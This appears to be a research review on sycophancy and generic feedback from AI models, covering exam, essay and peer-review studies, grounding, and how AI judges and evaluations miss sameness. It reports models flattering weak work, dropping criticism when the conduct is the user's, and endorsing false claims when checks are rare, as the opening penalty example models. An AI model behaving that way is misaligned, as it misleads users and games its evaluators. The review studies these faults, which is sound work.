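Agreement and genericness could still have a common cause, because a vague answer, like agreement, avoids contradicting the user. Suppose that an assistant loses 1 point of reward for contradicting the user, 4 points for endorsing a false claim if the labeler checks it, and half a point for a vague answer, because it is unhelpful. When the user's claim is false, endorsing it loses the least on average if labelers check fewer than one claim in eight. If they check more, a vague answer loses the least. Correcting the user always loses more than answering vaguely. On this account, the same penalty for contradiction leads to agreement when checks are rare and vagueness when they are more common.

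*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for a link between agreement and genericness. The researchers showed seven models posts from Reddit, first as a stranger's and then as the user's own. Between 27.7% and 46.3% of a model's critical judgements of a stranger's conduct disappeared when the stranger became the user. Models that had disagreed with a stranger's opinion almost never switched to full agreement when the opinion was the user's. They more often found some merit in it or took no position. GPT-5 took no position on 17.6% of the opinions it had earlier opposed. Adding a note that the user had been feeling angry increased GPT-4o's shifts from disagreement to no position by 63.2 percentage points.

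The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the researchers asked the models to comment on the stranger's post but gave them the user's post with no request. A model may have withheld some criticism of the user's post because nobody had asked for it.

Li and colleagues call this retreat "evasive sycophancy". *Beacon* (2025) describes a similar "hedged sycophancy", in which non-committal language implicitly affirms the user's premise, and *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) counts leaving out a relevant concern as a form of endorsement. But a non-committal answer can be specific. In one post, a juror boasted of hiding a past acquaintance with the defendant and pushing for a conviction. A model first called this conduct highly unethical. When the same person was described as sad, it said instead that it was interesting how they had kept their cool and not revealed the connection.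 This reply avoids judgement, but it is so specific to the juror's story that it would make no sense to anyone else.

Agreement and evasion can also move in opposite directions. When a note described the user as sad, lonely or distressed, models generally became less likely to turn partial agreement into full agreement but more likely to take no position, so a test that counted only agreement would show an improvement.

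Disagreement can also be generic. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested how seven models, including GPT-5.5, helped users who repeated false statements while asking for study resources or academic papers. It labelled individual phrases as affirmation or pushback and found both in 29.4% of the answers. One indirect correction said that a claim "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification", which could apply to many claims. In an experiment with 300 people, English speakers rated the false statements as inaccurate 28.7% of the time after reading indirect pushback, compared with 46.7% after an explicit refutation.

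A reluctance to contradict the user doesn't explain every vague answer. If the student had made a sound argument for a later start, "There are good points on both sides" would be generic and would withhold agreement she deserved. *From Preference Data to Personalization* describes a related habit of hedging on correct claims to avoid seeming dismissive of people who aren't in the conversation. A reluctance to contradict also doesn't explain detailed flattery like Claude's remark about "jumble" and "balance", since a vaguer compliment would have avoided contradiction just as well.

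The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured vague answers but chose sycophantic ones slightly less often than people did. Training an assistant with such a reward model could therefore make it vaguer without making it more agreeable. The AI judges in the same study favoured both kinds of answer, so training on their labels could produce both faults without either causing the other.

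To tell whether genericness and undeserved agreement are one drift or two, researchers would have to measure both in the same responses. They could collect one model's comments, at each stage of training, on essays that all argue for a later school start, some sound and some with known flaws. The shuffle test would measure how well each comment fits the other essays, and the known flaws would let researchers check whether its praise is deserved. If there is one drift, both faults should increase at the same stages, and the more generic comments on a flawed essay should also be more flattering. Training against flattery alone should then make comments more specific. If there are two drifts, this training could leave genericness unchanged or even increase it, as in the penalty example.

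None of these studies tested whether a response would suit other prompts. Those that labelled two behaviours in the same responses looked at affirmation and indirectness, but an indirect answer can still be specific. The closest evidence on timing comes from Yang and colleagues, who found that validation and indirectness both jumped during supervised fine-tuning, as expected if models learn them from the same examples. These results are averages over thousands of responses, so they don't show whether validation and indirectness increased in the same responses.

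## Generic comments in feedback on essays, exams and papers

A reader can check a comment on a document against the document itself, so studies of feedback are the closest available test of the complaint about generic agreement. These studies cover exam answers, lesson plans, essays and scientific papers, and their results vary widely.

### Praise for weak answers

The most direct comparison with human teachers is Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026), *Beyond Score Accuracy*, which analysed comments on 3,041 exam answers to 50 open-ended computer science questions at a Spanish university. Instructors graded each answer from 0 to 10 and wrote a comment, as did three commercial models: DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen-flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The models received the question, the student's answer and the instructor's ideal answer, but no sample feedback. They had to score each answer on coverage, reasoning,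 terminology and transfer of the concept, then write a comment.

The table covers the weakest answers, which instructors had graded 0 to 2. A program scored tone from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive) based on vocabulary.

| Comments on the weakest answers | Instructors | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a misconception | 31.5% | 5–7% |
| Include praise | 22.6% | 47–57% |
| Suggest an improvement | 3.3% | 60–77% |
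| Average tone | −0.07 | +0.17 to +0.26 |

The instructors' tone rose steadily with the grade, to +0.45 for the best answers, while the models' tone was positive at every grade and varied little. Yet the models' grades correlated at about 0.8 with the instructors' and separated weak answers from strong ones much better than their comments did. A student who had confused two concepts would often learn from the models' comments which points she had left out, but seldom what she had confused.

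Zhao and colleagues detected misconceptions with keyword rules based on words such as "incorrect", which would miss a comment that corrected a mistake in other words. The models' comments averaged 23 to 28 words, compared with 59 for the instructors', which left the models less room to explain an error. A model that has to score how well an answer covers an ideal one may also tend to list omissions. The instructors, for their part, rarely told the weakest students how to improve. The researchers call the models' suggestions generic, but they did not test whether those suggestions would fit other answers.

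GPT-4, an older model, did better on explanation in Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* Given the instructors' solutions and scoring guidelines, it wrote 2,389 comments for 70 students who took a mock statistics exam in Munich. The researchers coded 276 of the comments by hand, and 97% explained why the answer was right or wrong. Personal praise such as "Well done!" appeared in 68% of them but made up only 3% of the text.

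The exam software instructed GPT-4 to "consistently use positive, motivating language", so the praise may have little to do with GPT-4's training. GPT-4 still gave personal praise far more often to students with full marks than to students who scored zero. The study did not compare GPT-4's feedback with human feedback.

When GPT-4 explained an answer, it could also make errors that are impossible in a comment like "good effort, review this topic." About 7% of its comments contained an error, and 137 of those 167 comments responded to incorrect answers. In 30 of them, GPT-4 treated a yes-or-no variable for having children as the number of children.

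Researchers learn little from counting praise unless they also examine the criticism beside it. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models' Educational Feedback in Higher Education*, Agostini and Picasso (2026) asked seven models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to assess 35 projects in which groups of trainee teachers had redesigned a failed lesson. The prompt supplied a grading rubric and asked for an impartial assessment, constructive suggestions and specific references to the work. It did not ask for praise, but all seven models praised every project. They corrected errors in 0% to 14% of projects.

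That low figure is less serious than it looks, because the category mostly covers formal errors such as spelling. Every model criticised the approach in at least 74% of projects. Given the same prompt, Mixtral criticised the content in 14% of projects and GPT-4o in 23%, while three other models did so in 86%. The researchers did not compare these comments with human ones, and they used GPT-4o to code the feedback, including its own.

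The coding scheme also recorded only whether each type of comment was present. Agostini and Picasso list "Consider the integration of digital technologies to support learning" as an example of advice specific to the assignment, though it would fit almost any lesson plan. An assistant could therefore get full marks for advice by giving stock suggestions.

### What praise displaces

Unlike these studies, *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of praise to see what happened to the rest of the comment. The researchers had GPT-5 write six types of comment on each of the 37 answer options to seven multiple-choice biology questions. The standard type told the student whether the answer was right and explained the gap in knowledge or reasoning. The other five each added something, such as highlighted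 keywords or praise and encouragement. GPT-5 was not to reveal the correct answer in any of them.

The researchers graded all 222 comments. They also had 321 Japanese high school students answer the questions, read a comment and revise any wrong answer. The last column excludes comments that gave away the answer.

| Type of comment | Named an error (of 37) | Low specificity (of 37) | Correct on first revision |
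|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28 | 0 | 64.2% |
| Highlighted keywords | 31 | 0 | 58.2% |
| Complete coverage | 30 | 0 | 52.9% |
| New knowledge | 30 | 0 | 52.1% |
| Praise and encouragement | 2 | 20 | 48.6% |
| Concrete steps | 32 | 0 | 46.9% |

All 20 comments with low specificity were of the type designed to be positive. Each question had only one correct answer, so at most seven of these comments can have been about correct answers, and at least 13 gave students with wrong answers no guidance on what to revise. The researchers intended GPT-5 to point out errors as well as give praise, but it named an error in only two of these comments. The model and the questions were the same throughout, so the instruction to be positive probably caused the low specificity.

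This is direct evidence that praise can displace content, but it is limited. It comes from one model and seven questions, and the researchers graded types of comments they had designed themselves. Thirty of the 37 praising comments still included some of the reasoning, about as many as for the standard type. GPT-5 mostly left out the statement that the student had made a mistake. One would expect this if pressure to please produced vagueness as well as flattery, although here the pressure came from a prompt.

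Students who read praise corrected their answers less often than those who read the standard comment, and were less likely to call the comment trustworthy. The loss of specificity may not fully explain the lower accuracy, since comments with concrete steps named errors most often and students did no better with those.

### Specific every week, and still repetitive

A prompt can also push a model towards the details of a text. Karjus and colleagues studied a course in which 283 Estonian undergraduates wrote up to 13 short essays and pasted each one, with a shared prompt, into a chatbot of their choice. Most used ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-5 and later GPT-5.1 by default. The prompt's instructions were to give supportive but critical feedback in one paragraph, connect suggestions to the writer's own ideas and avoid generalities.

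GPT-5.4 almost always graded this feedback 4 or 5 out of 5 for specificity. After the fourth essay, the chatbot received a revised prompt with instructions to make more concrete comments and name problems explicitly. The share of feedback with the top grade then rose from 2% to 11%.

Students called the feedback helpful in 57% of their 2,988 reactions, mixed in 34% and unhelpful in 9%. Specificity had no clear relation to helpfulness. Each extra point on the specificity scale raised the estimated odds of a "helpful" verdict by about 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 9% fall to a 59% rise. An extra point cut the estimated odds of a complaint about generic or repetitive feedback by about 39%, with an interval that only just excludes no effect. The narrow range of grades makes both estimates uncertain.

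However, the study estimated that, at the same specificity grade and week, the odds of a complaint about generic or repetitive feedback were about 2.4 times as high with the revised prompt as with the original. This may be because the judge graded each comment alone, while students read a new one every week. Feedback can refer to the current essay throughout and still repeat the previous week's structure, as the empathic replies described earlier did. The share of students who mainly described the feedback as giving usable advice fell from 67% for the first essay to 43% for the last.

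General fatigue with the course could also explain that decline, as Karjus and colleagues note. The study had no human feedback for comparison. A detector classified 40% of the essays as wholly or partly AI-written, so many of the comments responded to another model's prose.

### Reviews of scientific papers

For papers, the best-known evidence against the complaint that feedback is generic is a 2023 shuffle test by Liang and colleagues. GPT-4's feedback overlapped with a human reviewer's about as much as two human reviewers' feedback overlapped with each other. When Liang and colleagues swapped GPT-4's feedback between papers, most of its overlap with human reviews disappeared. The prompt asked for possible reasons to reject the paper as well as reasons to accept it, so GPT-4 had to look for faults.

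The researchers also surveyed 308 scientists who had received GPT-4's feedback on their own papers. About 64% thought it was more specific than at least some human reviews, but only 14% thought it was more specific than many. Some found it too vague to act on. On machine learning papers, GPT-4 asked for experiments on more datasets about twice as often as human reviewers did, and commented on novelty less than a tenth as often. A request for more datasets suits most papers in that field, whereas judging novelty requires knowing what the particular paper contributes.

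In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) compared reviews of different papers, using all 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. A detector had labelled 21% of the reviews as AI-generated. The average similarity between reviews of different papers was 0.486 for those labelled AI-generated and 0.467 for the rest, a difference of 0.29 standard deviations.

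The difference was much larger when the researchers had AI reviewers assess 60 of the papers themselves. Reviews of different papers had a similarity of 0.470 for people, 0.553 for Claude and 0.646 for GPT-5.1. Reviews of the same paper were also more alike when AI wrote them, at 0.882 compared with 0.811 for people. The gap between same-paper and different-paper similarity roughly indicates how much a review depends on its paper. It is 0.34 for people, 0.33 for Claude and 0.24 for GPT-5.1. Only GPT-5.1 looks clearly more generic than people by this measure, which is approximate because the same-paper figure combines the AI reviewers.

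The AI reviewers also reused stock questions, such as whether the authors could provide more details or how sensitive the method was. GPT-5.1 used "If not, can you comment on" in its reviews of 13.3% of the papers, and Claude used "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7%. The human reviewers' most common phrases appeared in their reviews of fewer than 1% of papers.

This comparison is between one program and thousands of people, and a single person who reviewed 60 papers would probably repeat some phrases too. A stock opening can also lead to a specific question, such as how the method handles a sensor that fails halfway through a recording. However, Baumann and colleagues found a larger difference in the sections on weaknesses and questions than in whole reviews, so the similarity doesn't come only from standard summaries and compliments.

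The choice of model makes a large difference. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, had Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-VL and GPT-5 review 50 papers submitted to ICLR and 31 from *Nature Communications*, using prompts built from each venue's own guidelines. GPT-5 raised 46% of the concerns classed as essential in the original human reviews, compared with 26% for Qwen and 22% for Llama. GPT-5's ICLR reviews also scored higher than the human ones on an automatic measure of detail.

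GPT-5's conference reviews were also much longer, averaging 3,447 words compared with 454 for human reviewers. When the researchers adjusted for the number of concerns in each review, GPT-5 covered about as many of the concerns raised by human reviewers as another human reviewer did. They still list generic criticism among the weaknesses of AI reviews.

The ratings depended on the paper even less than the comments did. Llama gave nearly every paper an 8, which is as uninformative as calling every essay "well-argued". It averaged 8.00 for papers that the conference accepted and 8.03 for those it rejected, while human reviewers averaged 5.18 and 3.65. GPT-5 was also generous, but it rated accepted papers somewhat higher, averaging 7.29 for them and 6.41 for rejected ones.

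The most favorable result for AI reviewers comes from Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature*-family journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. On a measure that combined all three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, while the top-rated human reviewer of each paper averaged 48.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as the top-rated human.

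These models could open the supplementary files and source code, could make at most five criticisms, and had to support each one with quotations. In one review, the AI reviewer quoted a line of the authors' code and explained how it would fail on nearly redundant data, a comment that would make no sense for another paper. The human reviewers could make more than five criticisms and didn't have to quote, which probably lowered their average.

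The same study distinguishes generic comments from a lack of variety. Two AI reviewers of the same paper overlapped 21.0% of the time, compared with 3.1% for two human reviewers. A panel of AI reviewers would therefore offer fewer perspectives than a panel of people, even if every criticism were specific to the paper.

### Prompt, length, model size or training

Every model in these studies was a finished assistant. None of the researchers compared a base model with its preference-tuned version, so the studies cannot establish that preference tuning makes feedback generic.

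Generic feedback may well come from the prompt rather than from preference tuning. Asking GPT-5 to be positive removed nearly all mention of errors, while giving the same model strict instructions for reviewing *Nature*-family papers produced criticisms that experts rated highly. Length limits may explain part of the difference in the Spanish exam study, but generic feedback can also be long, as some of the AI reviews with stock questions ran to many hundreds of words.

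*GOODPOINT* (Mun, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that model size matters as well, and also tests the effect of further training. Without training for the task, two small assistants, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, gave bland comments on scientific papers. One author who received Qwen's feedback said it was not specific enough to judge whether it was valid.

The researchers used authors' replies to their reviewers as a training signal. A comment counted as successful if the authors agreed with it and promised to act on it in a revision or in future work. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on successful human comments, then applied DPO to pairs of comment sets. In some pairs, the preferred set contained more successful comments. In others, the rejected set contained good comments that another model had rewritten to be generic, vague, inaccurate, trivial or harsh.

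Thirteen researchers then rated feedback on their own papers, with 62 to 65 comments from each model.

| Model | Comments judged valid | Specificity | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before this training | 41.5% | 2.89 | 2.25 |
| Qwen3-8B after both stages | 58.1% | 3.50 | 2.77 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.3% | 4.42 | 3.40 |

The gains in specificity and helpfulness were statistically significant, but the gain in validity was not. Training also cut the average number of comments from about 21 to 6, so part of the improvement may come from leaving out weak ones. Making fewer comments can't be the only way to improve feedback, because GPT-5.2 also made about 21 comments per paper and did best on the researchers' automatic test of success.

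That test predicts whether authors would accept a comment and act on it. Fine-tuning raised Qwen's predicted success rate only from 8.0% to 9.2%, and DPO raised it to 14.7%. Fine-tuning did more to make Qwen agree with points that several human reviewers had raised. But the fine-tuned model's other successful comments were mostly requests for more datasets, a suggestion GPT-4 had overused in 2023. After DPO, these other comments covered a wider range of subjects.

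Preference tuning made feedback more specific here because the researchers had built specificity into the preferences, so the method doesn't have to produce generic comments. The experiment can't show why Qwen3-8B's comments were bland to begin with, because the model had already been post-trained as an assistant. Its size may be part of the reason, since Gemini 3 Flash, a larger assistant, received higher ratings on every measure without this extra training.

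## Engagement with the user's material, and whether evaluators notice its absence

An outsider could observe whether a reader was engaged with the student's essay. An engaged reader would respond to a particular point, such as the sentence about grades, and would catch the faulty inference. If it was unclear whether classes had shrunk before or after the timetable changed, the reader would ask. If the student cut the sentence about class sizes, the reader's comment would change.

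Taking up a user's point is the easiest of these to imitate, because a paraphrase can pass for it. Galetzka and colleagues count repetition as a failure to inform, separate from genericness. If someone has just mentioned that *Pulp Fiction* came out in 1994, a reply asking whether they knew that it came out in 1994 is specific but tells them nothing new. *Writer-Defined AI Personas for On-Demand Feedback Generation* (2023) reports a similar complaint from a writer whose comments from GPT-3.5 began by describing the text: "But the thing is, I wrote that."

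Detecting a planted error is a stricter test of engagement because an assistant can't pass it by paraphrasing. The test is also narrow, since a comment can miss the error and still make good use of the rest of the essay.

### Checks of shared understanding

Linguists call what people do in conversation to make sure they understand each other grounding. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) studied three kinds of grounding act: asking what someone meant, asking a follow-up question, and acknowledging a message ("I see"). They took 300 human conversations from emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. At each turn of the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point and had it write the next message.

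GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than human messages to contain a grounding act. In the emotional support conversations, people asked a follow-up question in 27.9% of their messages, and GPT-3.5 did so in 10.8%.

To test whether training was responsible, the researchers put a small Mistral model through supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, saving ten copies at each stage. They measured how closely each copy agreed with people about where in a conversation to use each act. Agreement showed no trend during fine-tuning but fell for all three acts as DPO went on. A possible reason is that 13.8% of the preferred answers in the DPO data contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. That dataset was synthetic, so it may not reflect human preferences.

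Lower agreement doesn't necessarily mean fewer checks. The Mistral model's follow-up questions fell from 20.0% of messages to 16.0% after DPO, but its bare acknowledgements rose from 12.1% to 19.1%, and its requests for clarification stayed below 1%. The evidence for an actual decline comes from a set of Llama models trained on human preferences, in which grounding acts fell by an average of 7.0% after reinforcement learning and 12.1% after DPO.

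Counting questions is a poor measure of engagement, because a question like "What is the strongest objection to your main claim?" adds to the count but could follow any essay. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to ask more, its follow-up questions rose to 42.3% of messages, well above the human rate, but it got hardly any better at asking them where a person would have.

Those experiments used staged conversations. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) analyzed logs of real ones from WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat. Assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their turns and users in 6% of theirs, and users asked roughly 16 times as many follow-up questions as assistants. In 45% of their turns, assistants gave more than the user had reasonably asked for. The researchers see this as a substitute for asking, since a long answer can cover several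 readings of an unclear request.

The clarification figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it compares assistants with users, who have a different role. In the study's conversations where a person played the assistant, that person also asked for clarification in only 2% of turns. The gap in follow-up questions is harder to explain by role, because users in those conversations asked only 1.7 times as many follow-up questions as the person playing the assistant. However, the tasks differed somewhat from those in the chatbot logs.

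The same researchers built a test, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening requests to chatbots. Depending on the request, the right response is to ask a follow-up question, ask for clarification or answer. The models they tested, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23% accuracy, below the 33% expected from choosing at random. They were right 96% of the time when no question was needed and 2% of the time otherwise, so they almost always answered without asking anything.

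Some of those failures may be mislabeled. A program sorted the requests by predicting what each user would do next, and it scored 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One request it sorted as calling for a follow-up question is for a blog name of at most five characters, and that user would probably prefer a list of names.

Assistants now ask clarifying questions more often, and research has moved on to whether they retain the answers. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examines whether shared understanding is preserved when an agent compresses a conversation into memory and acts on it in a later session.

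### Unused material or a safe summary

When an assistant calls a student's essay well argued, it may not have taken into account two sentences that undermine her proof, or it may have done so and still produced a safe summary. The reply would look the same in both cases, but in the second, asking for blunter comments might be enough to bring out the criticism.

One test is to alter the document, for example by deleting the sentence about class sizes, and collect twenty comments on each version of the essay. If both sets are equally complimentary and neither mentions class sizes, the sentence made no visible difference. However, this result can't separate the two explanations, because an assistant that detected the flaw but didn't mention it would also produce matching sets.

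Follow-up questions can show why an assistant left out the criticism. The researcher could ask what changed at the school last autumn, and then whether the third paragraph proves its claim. An assistant that can't answer the first question missed the fact. One that mentions the smaller classes but defends the proof missed the fallacy. One that immediately offers class sizes as a rival explanation could have made the criticism from the start.

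Even then, an assistant that can use a sentence when asked about it may not have used it in its earlier reply. A chatbot processes the whole conversation again for each reply, so the question may have directed it to that sentence. The question also hints at doubt, and a sycophantic assistant might go along with it. Asking the same question about essays with sound arguments would show how often that happens.

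A cleaner approach is to get two different judgements from the same material, which two studies described earlier did without setting out to. The models Zhao and colleagues tested gave weak exam answers low grades, then wrote comments with a positive tone at every grade. The models Li, Menon and colleagues tested criticised a stranger's conduct but often dropped the criticism when the same conduct was the user's. In both studies, the models had used the material well enough to judge it, so the safe-summary explanation fits better.

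AI reviewers look worse in the largest test with altered documents. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, started with 133 accepted papers on AI and language processing and had a language model plant flaws in their reasoning. The language model changed one paper's claim that its system beat text-only systems and earlier speech systems into a claim that it beat all existing models. In another paper, it lowered a score in a results table from 0.907 to 0.807, so the conclusion no longer followed.

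Twelve review-writing systems, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, reviewed 391 versions of papers with flaws planted in the reasoning and 540 harmless versions, which differed from the originals only in things like spelling, layout or grammatical voice. A system that took the reasoning into account should have written more about soundness, made fewer positive remarks and given a lower score when the reasoning was faulty. The planted flaws did not have a significantly larger effect than the harmless edits on any of these measures for any of the twelve systems.

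In a sample of 48 papers, a harmless edit to a paper changed much of what its review asserted. Depending on the system, only 27% to 57% of the assertions in either the review before the edit or the one after it appeared in both. The systems were therefore responding to the papers' wording or varying for no good reason, while the papers' logic made no measurable difference.

This variation also makes the test less sensitive. Dycke and Gurevych checked their measures with an artificial reviewer that always reported the flaw and lowered the score, and the effect was obvious. But that reviewer paraphrased a single existing review, so it had little of the random variation of the real systems. If a real system caught an occasional flaw, the test might not have detected it. The study also had no human reviewers for comparison, and many of them would miss a changed figure in a table.

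Dycke and Gurevych acknowledge they can't tell whether the systems failed to find the relevant passages or found them and missed the fallacy. Deliberately safe summaries are a less likely explanation here than in feedback to a student, because a reviewer's job is to criticise. Newer systems may do better. The AI reviewers that Kim and colleagues tested had to support every criticism with quotations, and experts rated their criticisms highly.

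### Why a stock reply can satisfy people

While developing the chatbot Meena, Google researchers showed how easily stock replies can pass an evaluation. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* describes GenericBot, which answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowdworkers judged 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot that produced real conversation.

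The researchers therefore also asked the crowdworkers whether each reply that made sense was specific to the conversation. The crowdworkers rated 39% of DialoGPT's replies as specific and none of GenericBot's. Averaged over the two measures, DialoGPT scored 51% and GenericBot 35%.

Raters found specificity harder to judge than sensibleness. Their agreement was 0.42 for sensibleness and 0.30 for specificity, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

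A fluent paragraph of generalities is harder to spot than a bot with only two phrases, which anyone can recognize after a few turns. Psychologists have known since 1949 that people can mistake generalities for descriptions of themselves in particular. That year, Bertram Forer gave everyone in a group the same personality sketch, and people rated it as accurate, each believing it was individual. *Heuristic Reasoning in AI* (2024) explains that such descriptions, known as Barnum statements, are broad enough for nearly anyone to accept but can seem uniquely insightful, especially to people inclined to accept praise.

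"This is a thoughtful, well-argued essay with a clear structure" is a Barnum statement because it could describe many essays. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) tested a related effect by giving people fictitious predictions about themselves, supposedly from an AI system. Participants found positive predictions more valid, personalised, reliable and useful. This is better evidence about flattery than about vagueness, and a prediction is harder to check than a comment on a text. A closer equivalent of Forer's experiment would give half the students in a class a comment written for someone else's essay, and ask all of them how well the comment they received fits their own.

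Research on empathy offers related evidence. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, people rated replies from three models as more empathic (averages of 4.14 to 4.20) than replies from humans with a background in psychology (3.71). About nine in ten of the models' replies followed one short template, and only 1% to 11%, depending on the model, contained a question about the person's situation. The raters weren't necessarily wrong, because someone in distress reads one reply, and a good template may serve that person well. But a rating of how empathic a reply seems can't show that thousands of other people received the same sequence of moves.

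Being asked questions can also make people less critical. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Each task came with three firm requirements and left three preferences open. Half the participants received a recommendation straight away, and the rest first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement. For instance, the lock had to be in place within a week, but the recommended one took two weeks to arrive.

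| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they did not report more trust in the assistant. Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because the recommendations they received did match their preferences, and they also accepted more of the correct ones. But they were most easily misled on the points the assistant had asked about, accepting 60% of the recommendations with a flaw there, compared with 43% when the flaw was elsewhere. They could fail to notice that a paragraph broke a written requirement when it matched what they had just said they wanted.

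The participants were checking someone else's requirements, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own. Still, even people who face no clarifying questions miss many problems. In a pilot by Zheng and colleagues, six of the 21 participants spotted the broken requirement, and only one spotted a recommendation that contradicted its source.

### What AI judges miss

AI judges tend to favor completeness. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) compared six models' ratings of the 222 biology comments described in the previous section with those of the 321 students. Both used a three-point scale for six criteria, such as trustworthiness and ease of understanding. In 92 cases, at least two models rated a comment more than a point higher than the students did.

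Of those 92 cases, 34 involved comments designed to cover everything a student would need to reach the answer. Each of the six types supplied a sixth of the comments, so an even split would be about 15 cases per type. Comments with concrete steps and comments with praise accounted for 16 cases each, barely more than an even share. The study therefore gives clear evidence that models especially overrate breadth, but little evidence that they especially overrate praise.

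Comments can be broad without being generic, and the researchers graded none of the comprehensive comments as low in specificity. But a judge that rewards coverage would tend to prefer a page of remarks on structure, tone and evidence to the one sentence about class sizes. This would fit with Bharadwaj and colleagues' finding that reward models favor vague overviews. Students may also be right to want less, since they corrected their answers less often after comprehensive comments than after standard ones.

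Some of the reasons the models gave for their ratings raise doubts about whether they engaged with the feedback. They said that a comment was "consistent with the teacher's explanation", when the researchers had given them no teacher's explanation. An AI judge can evidently assess feedback without engaging with it, as a bland assistant does when it comments on an essay.

Answers to open-ended requests are also hard to evaluate because people disagree about which is best. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 such answers and compared the averages with scores from six reward models and four AI judges. The scores matched the human ratings less well among answers of similar quality and among those the raters disagreed about most. The researchers conclude that reward models overvalue one answer when people consider several equally good.

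Part of that result is expected, because a correlation falls when the things being compared become more alike, even if the judge's errors stay the same size. The result may still matter for training, because optimisation with a small β can turn an arbitrary preference between two equally good answers into a near-certainty.

No judge, human or artificial, can detect sameness from one answer at a time. Most evaluations average the scores of individual answers. If s(x,y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, an assistant's average on that prompt is

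Σ π(y|x) · s(x,y)

where π(y|x) is the probability that it gives each answer. This sum is as high as it can be when the assistant always gives the top-scoring answer. An assistant that varies its answers can equal that but never beat it. Suppose a thousand people each ask for a metaphor about time, and a judge gives every answer 4 out of 5. The average is 4 whether they received a thousand different metaphors or a thousand rivers.

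Jiang and colleagues had to pool answers from different companies' models to find that the models converged. From the 1,250 answers to each request, they picked out the 50 most alike. If every model had its own distinctive answers, all 50 could have come from one model, but on average they came from about eight.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes failures that leave every measurement in use looking normal. In one case it cites, a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluations while the diversity of its output fell by a factor of 6.5. Bajaj distinguishes between failures that nobody could detect from the available signals and failures that evaluators could detect with a measurement they haven't set up. Sameness is the second kind for a company, which can compare thousands of responses. The student has only one reply to judge from, unless she asks again or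 compares replies with a classmate.

A judge can at least guess from a single reply whether it is generic. With a few other essays to compare against, the judge would not have to guess.

### When users notice, and when a generic answer is right

Some users, however, clearly notice when an answer isn't what they wanted. In the chatbot logs that Shaikh and colleagues studied in 2025, people corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns, compared with 3% when a person played the assistant. Repeat users of WildChat began about 11% of their sessions by restating a request from the previous half hour. The logs don't show how often the problem was a generic answer.

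Writers in *Writer-Defined AI Personas for On-Demand Feedback Generation* called GPT-3.5's comments "very generic" and "too abstract", even though participants found the feedback helpful overall. A user can therefore rate feedback as helpful but still call it generic if asked.

What users notice probably depends on what they already know. Someone who asked for JavaScript and got Python can see the mistake immediately. But if a student believes she has proved her point, the comment "well-argued" looks to her like an accurate reading of her essay.

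Sometimes a generic answer is the right one. TWiT's *Here's Why AI Sounds So Generic* (2026) describes an October test in which the presenter Mikah Sargent asked GPT-6, in five fresh chats, for a short text cancelling dinner that night with his friend Sam. All five replies apologised and cancelled, and two were identical. None gave a reason or proposed another day.

Sargent hadn't given a reason or another day, so a more specific text would have needed invented facts. Inventing them would break Grice's maxims, under which a cooperative speaker doesn't say more than the exchange requires or anything they lack evidence for. An evaluator who marked those five texts down for being generic would be rewarding fabrication.

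The test also worked as an altered-document test. When Sargent added that work had run late and that Thursday was possible, all three of GPT-6's new replies included both details, so it could use the material once there was some.

People also give generic replies. In the Meena evaluation, 97% of human replies made sense, but their average score across sense and specificity was 86%, which implies that about 75% were specific. A reply like "That's nice" is often enough in ordinary conversation, so a developer who pushed an assistant towards 100% specificity would be aiming for something people don't do.

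Zero output diversity is ideal for a question with one correct answer. Sargent also asked for the capital of Australia in five fresh chats and got Canberra every time.

The praise-and-advice reply in the essay example still has no excuse. The student had supplied both sentences needed to find the flaw, whereas Sargent's first request contained nothing to be specific about.

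## Ways to get more varied and more specific answers

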